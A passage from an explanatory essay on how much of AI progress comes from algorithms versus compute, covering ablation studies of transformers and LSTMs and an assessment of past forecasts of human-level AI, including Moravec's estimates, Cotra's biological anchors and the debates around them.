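| Those of 1989 | 82 |
| Modern formula for measuring the error | 87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 32 |

He judged every change on the same test images, so a difference of ten mistakes may be luck, but a fall from 82 to 32 is too large to be luck. Modern methods therefore removed about 60 per cent of the errors. LeCun's workstation could have run all these methods, though training would have taken almost 12 days instead of three because the last two changes need more passes through the images.

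Finding the changes would have been harder. Karpathy could test an idea in minutes, whereas a researcher with one workstation, on which each run took three to 12 days, could have tested 30 to 120 ideas a year. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) has since turned the exercise into notebooks for students.

Hinton's list of past mistakes includes the wrong non-linearity, but Karpathy saw no substantial gain when he changed only that in the original network. This doesn't refute Hinton, because the network has just a few layers and weak error signals do the most harm in deep ones. Karpathy also notes that several well-known later inventions, such as shortcuts between layers, matter mainly in much larger networks. A tiny transformer did worse than LeCun's design. A researcher in 1989 who had thought of these ideas might well have tried them and dropped them.

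Karpathy also tried 50,000 training images instead of 7,291.

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 mistakes | 54 mistakes |
| Modern methods | 32 mistakes | 24 mistakes |

Here better methods and more data partly substitute for each other. The extra images eliminated a third of the errors with the old methods but only a quarter with the new ones, perhaps because the new methods already create extra examples by shifting images by a pixel.

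Training on the extra data also took more compute. With the old methods, Karpathy made 100 passes through the 50,000 images, so the network processed 5 million images instead of about 168,000. This would have taken LeCun's workstation about three months. Karpathy thought that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the network further.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

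Karpathy measured how much an old network could improve, while Hernandez and Brown measured how far the compute needed to reach an old result had fallen. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they trained later image networks, mostly from public code, until each matched the 79.1 per cent accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same period.

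The saving came partly from doing less arithmetic per pass through the photographs and partly from making fewer passes. GoogLeNet, from 2014, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed an eleventh as many passes. EfficientNet, the best network of 2019, did half as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet and needed four passes instead of 90.

The exact figure depends partly on training choices that have little to do with new ideas. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly in the later networks, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

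They nevertheless think 44 is probably too low as a measure of progress in image recognition, because it starts from AlexNet and leaves out AlexNet's own advantage over earlier methods. Those methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to do as well.

The study gives only a rough idea of which inventions mattered. Hernandez and Brown credit several, including shortcuts between layers, sparser connections and batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. When they removed batch normalisation from one design, the network learned nothing. They suspected that more careful initial weights would have let it learn anyway, so the result shouldn't be taken literally to mean that batch normalisation is infinitely valuable. Removing a part shows how much the rest of the design depends on it, which can be far more than the part added when it was introduced.

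### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues removed newer methods from language models more systematically, looking for the inventions behind the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency up to 2023. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the altered network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a network typically gives the right token a probability of only about 1 in 200. This is a low standard, but it was the lowest loss that every altered network could reach.

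| Component | What it does | Compute saved by the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the normalisation step | Rescales numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser | Turns error signals into changes of the weights | 1.67 times |
| Position encoding | Tells the network where each token stands in the text | 1.44 times |
| Non-linearity | Turns a unit's weighted sum into its output | 1.17 times |
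| Learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the steps during training | Under 1.05 times |

Multiplying these savings by the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gives 21.7, which would be the total gain if the improvements were independent. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9.

They explain the shortfall by comparing it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T did because its other parts do not suit the engine, so judging by its performance would overestimate how much modern engines had contributed. Adding up the results of single removals therefore overstates the inventions' combined contribution.

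The size of the shortfall is less certain. Between the early and the modern transformer, the gain expected from the single savings is 3.55. The fitted curves show only 1.33, but a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7. For the modern transformer against the LSTM, the individual runs give 5.9, which is even further below 21.7.

### Two methods with different slopes

The second set of experiments tested whether the gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, early transformers and modern transformers of various sizes on the same collection of web text. For each design, they then fitted a power law to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute.

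An invented example shows what to look for. Suppose that with an old method it takes 1,000 times as much compute to halve the loss, and with a new method only 100 times. "Loss" here means the part above the floor that no method can remove. If both methods have a loss of 8 at one unit of compute (C), the two power laws are

old method: loss = 8 × C^(−0.100)

new method: loss = 8 × C^(−0.151)

| Loss to reach | Compute with old method | Compute with new method | Advantage of new method |
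|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times |
| 2 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 times |

The new method's advantage over the old one grows 100-fold between the second row and the last because the developer uses more compute, even though the method does not change. If the two exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same in every row.

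If a third method always needs half as much compute as the second, it saves a factor of 2 over the second at every scale, and a factor of 20, 200 or 2,000 over the first, depending on the loss. All these figures are correct, so a statement that methods have become 200 times as efficient means little unless the reader knows the older method and the scale of the comparison.

The measured curves look like this example, with a smaller difference in slope. The exponent was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and 31,000 times with an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The ratio rises to about 77 if the curves are extended to the training budgets of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer.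 The early transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the component changes since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

The estimated advantage of a mixture-of-experts network depends heavily on which network it is compared with. A mixture-of-experts network passes each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, which saves arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this halves the compute needed at any scale, so the advantage over an ordinary modern transformer stays constant as training budgets grow. If budgets grow along their historical trend, the advantage over an LSTM increases by about 63 per cent a year.

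### The 3,360-fold reconstruction

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their assumed compute budget for a notable 2023 model, and multiplied the gains together.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's split between network size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
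| Other tested changes and mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The first two changes are scale-dependent, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total. The total is about a sixth or a seventh of the 22,000-fold estimate. The difference could come from better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, many small inventions that the experiments did not cover, or an error in the slopes.

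The evidence for the gain in the second row is weaker than for the first. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it by assuming that Hoffmann's formula is correct and that, before it appeared, developers had followed Kaplan's advice. They say it is unclear what many developers actually did.

The 88 per cent is the share of progress that came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute, not the share due to compute itself. The transformer, for example, was already better than the LSTM in small networks. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from all the changes at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years. On a log scale, that is a little over a third of the full 3,360-fold gain. The remaining factor of 168 appears only when the same methods run with about a million times as much compute.

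Like the 58 points in the first section's example, that 168 required both the new methods and the extra compute, so it can't be credited to either one alone. Here, though, experiments indicate that this shared part is large.

Such joint gains may account for much of the steady algorithmic progress in the statistical estimates, since training budgets grew about fourfold every year.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

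The largest transformer in these tests had 29 million weights. With 40 tokens of text per weight, it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so reaching the 2023 budget means extending the curves by a factor of about 65,000. Over that distance, a small error in slope has a large effect on the estimate. If the difference between the two exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller, with the curves still passing through the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is less sensitive to these variations than the total is.

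Slopes also depend on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues got nearly the same exponent for transformers as an earlier team that divided its text in the same way. Hoffmann's formula implies an exponent of 0.154, which differs from Gundlach's by more than twice the gap between the transformer and the LSTM. Gundlach's comparison of the two designs is still fair because both used the same text, but the gap might be wider or narrower on other data.

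The LSTM is probably the weakest part of the experiment. The team used one baseline design, with a single layer, and made some effort to improve it. Adding a second layer made the results worse, and removing dropout made them better. But researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at different sizes and very little time learning to do the same for LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope. They may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage by following earlier practice and tracing its errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage.

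Gundlach and colleagues cite three other studies. One, on speech, also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, while the other two found little change in slope between designs.

### Adding components instead of removing them

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that some inventions depend on compute and others do not. They added inventions to an older design, a small copy of GPT-2, at two sizes. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

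| Change | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues had classed the first three as independent of compute and the last two, which simplify how a transformer compares tokens, as dependent on it. They think the results confirm this classification.

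The results support that classification only weakly. The last two changes became less harmful in the larger network, but neither became useful. The combined gain from the supposedly independent changes fell by almost half instead of staying constant. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, although fully training the larger network takes about 600,000.

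The reported gain of 0.96 for sparse attention is also inconsistent with the losses. In the larger network, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified design (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition.

The experiment is more useful for what it suggests about how inventions combine. In the smaller network, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. In the larger one, the figures are 1.92 and 1.80. The effects nearly multiplied when the team added inventions to an old design, whereas in Gundlach's removals the combined gain was much smaller than the product. The two studies did not test the same inventions, but the difference in results is what one would expect if removing a part also disrupts the parts around it.

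A count of arithmetic misses some gains in speed. FlashAttention performs the same calculation while moving less data around the chip, so its gain in the table is about 1. But it cut the larger network's training time from 484 minutes to 320, which a developer who pays for chips by the hour would count as progress.

Sanderson and colleagues estimated, without running an experiment, that the transformer itself reduced the compute needed to train translation models by a factor of 20 to 50. They compared training compute figures published in the 2017 paper that introduced it. Gundlach's extrapolated factor of 77 is somewhat higher but roughly similar.

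### Data, and the replies of 2026

Neither team tested better training data. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han did so in September 2026 by combining model designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets ranged from the web pages used for GPT-2, about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection selected by a trained filter. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han concluded that most of the gain came from data.

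Patel and Han call it naive to infer that the work on models in those years mattered much less. One reason for caution is that their experiment was relatively small, according to the introduction reprinted in OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, and a small experiment can miss changes that help only at scale. Another is that GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison begins after the design change that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable. The two results are fairly consistent, since Gundlach and colleagues also measured only small gains from later changes to the transformer.

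A third figure is harder to reconcile with the first two. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, but the gain from early to modern transformers in Gundlach's tests was at most 2.7-fold. Better data, a better split between network size and text, and inventions made after 2023 could all have contributed to the 700-fold drop, but nobody has shown that they together account for it.

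Gundlach and colleagues have revised their results. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises the first version, in which the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 91 per cent of a 21,400-fold total gain at 2025 budgets. The revised total of 3,360-fold is lower partly because it stops at 2023, with a training budget about 15 times smaller. The measurements also changed, and the transformer's advantage at 2017 budgets fell from 91-fold to 77-fold.

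Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply from August 2026, uses the first version to estimate what would have happened without growth in compute. With training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months rather than every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the transformer. The estimate assumes that researchers would have found the same inventions either way.

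Forethought also argues that the paper understates its case. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, so the studies are better evidence that the gain grows than of how large it is.

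Nobody has measured a curve of this kind for the training that follows text prediction. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on reasoning problems to be scale-dependent, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models solve few. Its evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The benefit of filtering training data may even shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helps when compute is scarce, but leaving the data unfiltered works best when there is enough compute.

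## How past forecasts of human-level AI fared

Forecasters who think compute is the bottleneck can get a date for human-level AI from three numbers. Suppose that such a system needs R units of effective compute, that developers can afford C₀ units now, and that the affordable amount grows by a factor g every year. The wait in years is then

log(R / C₀) / log(g)

If human-level AI needs a million times the compute that is affordable when the forecast is made, and the affordable amount grows tenfold a year, the wait is six years. Records of prices and budgets give the affordable amount and a rough growth rate. Nobody has measured the required amount, because nobody has built the system, so most forecasters have estimated it from the brain. People who think a basic idea is missing cannot do this calculation, because they do not expect any affordable amount of compute to be enough without it.

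### Moravec's dates

Moravec compared the retina's work with steps in vision programs and estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scaled the estimate up to 10⁸ MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second, for the whole brain.

He had made several estimates before that one. In 2004 Moravec described how they had changed:

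| When | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

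The first two dates depended on a government project on the scale of the Apollo programme or the weapons laboratories, and nobody paid for one. The later dates relied only on falling prices. They moved little even though the target rose tenfold, partly because prices had begun to fall faster in the 1990s. Exponential growth also reduces the effect of an error in the target. In 1974 Moravec found that transistors were becoming 100 times cheaper every decade, and at that rate a tenfold error shifts the date by only five years.

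Hans Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. *Mind Children* forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. A $699 graphics card had about the same peak speed in 2017, and a $1,999 card reached 10¹⁴ in 2025. The graphics card comparisons are generous because most programs cannot use a card's full speed, but a forecast made decades earlier could easily have been wrong by a factor of a thousand.

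People disagree about whether Moravec predicted human-level AI by the dates he gave for hardware. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky invents a conversation in which Moravec announces human-level AI for about 2010. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano objected that Moravec's passage gives dates only for hardware, and that Moravec seemed to expect the larger effects between 2010 and 2030. Another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, found a prediction in Moravec's book of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years, or 2028. He also found a suggestion that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, so on that reading Moravec's deadline has not yet passed.

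No AI program reached human level on the supercomputers of 2004, as one would expect if computing power is necessary but not sufficient. Moravec's figure is also an estimate for running a mind, not training one. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second for 30 years performs about 10²³ operations in total. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took three times as many, and GPT-3 was not human-level. Either the brain does more calculation than Moravec thought, or people learn far more efficiently than neural networks do.

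According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted around 2000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) would arrive in the late 2020s.

### Forecasters who gave no date

McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take five to 500 years. In 1981, Minsky quoted McCarthy's range as four to 400 years (Muehlhauser 2016).

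McCarthy's 1977 range of 5 to 500 years is partly a joke, but it can still be scored. On the simplest reading, human-level AI is as likely to arrive 5 to 50 years ahead as 50 to 500, which puts the median at 50 years, or 2027. The year 2030 then gets a probability of about 0.4 per cent. Someone who in 1977 had spread their probability evenly over the 20 years from 2020 to 2039 would have given 2030 a probability of 5 per cent, and would deserve a score about 12 times as good as McCarthy's if human-level AI arrived that year. Someone who had chosen 1985 to 2004 instead would have given 2030 a probability of zero.

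Most people who forecast dates in those years were too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that a larger budget would then be enough to reach the intelligence of a human baby and later of Newton. He therefore expected progress to require one hard idea followed by scaling, and he underestimated how long both would take.

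Such optimism was not universal. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 per cent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. Only the last group was right, unless one thinks human-level AI existed by 2022.

McCarthy's refusal to give a date therefore did better than most dates forecast in the 1970s. But a range as wide as "five to 500 years" rules out very little and doesn't help anyone who has to plan. The range also needs updating as evidence comes in. McCarthy still thought in 2007 that nobody could predict the date. If a forecaster had repeated the same range that year, the median would have moved to 2057, even though computers had become thousands of times faster over the previous 30 years and there was a good deal of new evidence about what they could do. A forecaster who declines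 to give a date can still say what evidence would make them expect human-level AI sooner, and that claim can be tested before the date arrives.

### "Biological Anchors"

Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed forecast of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is not quite the same as human-level AI, though she bases most of her estimates of what it requires on human brains and learning.

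Epoch AI divides Cotra's question into two parts: how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when that amount would become affordable. For the first part she used six "anchors", or comparisons with biology:

- One anchor is the calculation a brain does between birth and adulthood.
- Another is all the calculation in the nervous systems of every animal during evolution. (Nematodes do most of it.)
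- A third assumes a network with about as many adjustable weights as the human genome has bytes.
- The other three assume a network about as powerful as a brain, trained by the methods of 2020. They differ in how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which she calls the horizon.

The longer a task's horizon, the more compute each training example takes. Suppose, in round numbers, that a network needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If each lasts an hour, it takes 3.6 × 10³², and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra gave these three anchors about two-thirds of the weight, and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all six of her anchors were much too low. Her median was about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly a trillion times what GPT-3 had used.

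For the second part, she forecast three trends. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every two years until 2040. After that, growth would slow as spending approached a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years.

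Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives Cotra's results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Her overall median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. In Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, called her forecast the one he found most informative on the subject.

### Yudkowsky's objection and two replies

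Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken, both in Cotra's forecast and in Moravec's. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Graphs exist for the first, but the second is hard to measure, and almost nobody knows anything about the third. Not knowing any one of them can make the forecast wrong.

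He illustrates this with a mock law in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the current minimum.

Yudkowsky was confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. Neurons are slow, usually firing at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do many things at once. A fast chip can imitate slow parallel parts by doing their work in turn, but the reverse is not always possible. He also estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the physical minimum energy for its calculations, and he saw no reason to think its software is close to perfect either. These arguments make it plausible that R could be far below Cotra's estimates, but they do not show that people will find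 such a design by any particular date.

His main objection was that researchers would probably reach AGI with a method that uses compute differently. If so, a careful estimate of the compute needed to train a brain-sized network would be irrelevant, much as the compute needed to simulate evolution became irrelevant once people could train networks directly.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's forecast bounds the date of TAI without describing how it will be built. If training a huge network would work, then TAI should arrive by the time somebody can afford to do that, either by that method or by a cheaper one. He quoted Cotra as saying that her model should underestimate the chance of TAI in the long run, because people would probably have found an entirely different path by 2075. She expected it to overestimate the chance in the short run, because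 data, testing or regulation might cause delays even when the compute was affordable.

Treating 2050 as an upper bound answers the charge that Cotra had ignored new methods, but it also makes the forecast less useful, because the bound is equally compatible with AGI in 2030 and in 2049. Cotra thought the various errors roughly cancelled out, and recommended reading her results as a rough central estimate, not only as a bound.

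A bound also requires the compute-intensive method to work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a GPT of the 2021 design, made as large as Cotra's estimates required, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". The evidence so far is mostly against this prediction. GPT-4.5 scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index without the new training for reasoning. But nobody has trained a network close to the size he was discussing, and much of the progress since GPT-4 has come from changes in training rather than size.

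Yudkowsky also cited Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that people always predict AI 30 years ahead. Cotra's median in 2020 was exactly 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts do not fit the rule closely, that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who used Cotra's analysis had medians of 15 years or less. This spread suggests that the analysis did little to determine their forecasts.

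Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the future of AI, made a different defence in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that compute had grown by many powers of ten since the beginning of AI, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few powers of ten. Forecasters should therefore consider compute, labour and time together but pay most attention to whichever has changed most. He also thought Yudkowsky had caricatured Moravec, who expected development to take far more compute than one human lifetime's worth.

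Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI theory, replied that algorithms can keep improving even if the amount of labour stays constant, because researchers' work determines how fast methods improve. If a team of fixed size doubles efficiency every year, its methods will be about 1,000 times as efficient after ten years. Kosoy also asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let the older kind of game search match AlphaGo, or a 1960s chatbot match GPT-3.

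Shulman accepted that growth rates alone cannot separate the contributions of hardware and software. He relied instead on evidence such as the chess experiments, and thought it showed that hardware contributed more. That is doubtful on the chess evidence alone, since software accounts for about half of the recent gains. He has a stronger case that compute can be the most useful quantity for forecasters to track even if it causes only half the progress, provided that the other half continues at a steady rate.

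### The growth of effective compute

In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened since in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He used a 2025 report card by John Crox, which tested Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research.

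Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, though they didn't account for developers also training each model for longer. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0.

The formula at the start of this section shows how much this matters. The table uses the twelve powers of ten between GPT-3 and Cotra's median requirement.

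| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to gain twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Correcting only physical compute | 4.6 times | 18 |
| Correcting only algorithms | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Correcting both | 10.7 times | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the forecast date is about 2042 at the expected growth rate and about 2032 at the corrected rate. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two rates on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's median was later than 2042 mainly because she expected growth to slow. After 2025, her trends for spending, prices and algorithms combine to give growth of only about 2.4-fold a year.

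Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, or a 1.7-fold gain each year, with some support from a summary of Grace's survey. She chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could work directly on a narrow test such as ImageNet but could not yet measure progress towards TAI.

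That adjustment explains only about a third of her error about algorithmic progress. The rest came from the AlexNet figure itself. Alexander argues that this figure was off because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which most of the possible savings had already been found, while efficiency improves faster on the hard tasks at the frontier.

The corrected rate is also less certain than it appears in the table, because Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is 1.5 to 64 times a year. At 1.5 times, effective compute would have grown 5.4-fold a year, and growth of twelve powers of ten would take more than 16 years. At Ho's later guess of 10 times, that growth would take under eight years. Cotra's figure of 1.3 is below the whole range, so it was almost certainly too low, but exactly how much too low is unknown.

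Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers, and says that this matches current expectations. But new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came mostly because Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Crox admits that this assumption is hard to ground in evidence, so the match with current expectations supports the method less than it seems.

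A more basic problem with scoring the date is that human-level AI has no agreed arrival date, and people do not agree on what would count. Alexander and Karnofsky both judged one forecast by another. Alexander calls Cotra's median about twenty years too late because most forecasters now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Karnofsky called Moravec's forecast impressive because he himself expected TAI around 2060. If progress stalls and AGI arrives in 2052, Cotra's date will look excellent even though her growth rates were wrong. The growth rates are the better test because they cover years that have already passed.

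Alexander is more favourable to the anchors themselves. He points out that removing all of them except the middle one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result, and concludes that the horizon hardly matters on a scale of twelve powers of ten. But the difference between a second and a year is seven and a half powers of ten, or more than 13 years at the expected growth rate. The average would change little because the high and low anchors happen to balance.

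Averaging several estimates helps when they measure the same thing with independent errors, but it helps less when most of them may be irrelevant to the question. Nobody has shown that the amount of computation done by ancient nematodes helps predict the cost of training an AI system, and giving an estimate based on it a small weight does not make that estimate informative.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had noticed in 2022 that Cotra treated the rates of change in prices and algorithms as single numbers, although she was unsure of them. If she had given each a range, her forecast would have been wider, and would probably have put the chance of the compute becoming affordable by 2030 higher than about 8 per cent. With two more years of data, Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. Nostalgebraist,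 a blogger who writes about language models, had complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, such as the one about algorithmic progress.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's new method has not appeared, because progress since 2020 has come from larger data centres and measurable gains in efficiency. He does not consider models that reason at length a large enough change to count. One could reasonably disagree, since with those models better performance no longer depended on a bigger training run, and Cotra was extrapolating from that relationship. An analyst can fit them into her model as algorithmic progress, but could do the same with almost any invention after the event. Yudkowsky's objection was about whether anyone could have predicted the size of the gain beforehand, and Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress suggests that she, at least, could not.

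Yudkowsky had a second argument for early dates. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and find them sooner. Alexander credits him for this, since either possibility led to a date before 2050. But Yudkowsky gave few numbers that anyone could score. The clearest was an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which he did not mean entirely seriously.

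### A tournament on Cotra's inputs

Cotra's errors look smaller beside other people's forecasts of the same quantities. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts on various large-scale risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions resembled Cotra's inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared the answers:

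| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

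With the superforecasters' numbers, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 instead of 2050, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly. Many of them had estimated current costs and then applied a modest multiplier.

By 2023 the most expensive known training run had already cost more than they expected for the end of 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025, at about $400 million. That is less than half of Cotra's figure and more than 11 times theirs, although they made their forecasts two years after hers and for a nearer date. (The two sets of questions differed slightly, and she had lowered her own estimate by 2022.)

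The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, where she had made her largest mistake. Their answer, which concerned image recognition rather than AI in general, implies a gain of about 1.5 times a year, still only half of Epoch AI's later estimate.

Both forecasts were too pessimistic about FLOP per dollar, though Cotra's was less so, partly because of corrections she had made in 2022. Her original estimate used an older chip, a half to a third as powerful as its successor, and rental prices two to three times what large companies pay. It also assumed that developers used a third of a chip's full speed, when they had reached about half. Together these corrections raise useful compute per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13, without any change in her view of the future.

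Hadshar warns that the tournament's participants would probably not have accepted Cotra's model. With their inputs, it gives about a 35 per cent chance of TAI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, defining TAI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75 per cent chance by 2070. The superforecasters had good records on short-range questions, but their answers about growth decades away were not fully consistent. They gave such growth a 3 per cent chance by 2100, although the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070.

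### Hanson and Yudkowsky on compute

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI between 2008 and 2013, before most people expected neural networks to succeed. They mainly disagreed about whether one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought this could happen within weeks or hours, partly because he expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware. Hanson had questioned Moravec in 1998 about what Moravec's theory left out, but in this debate he gave hardware more weight than Yudkowsky did.

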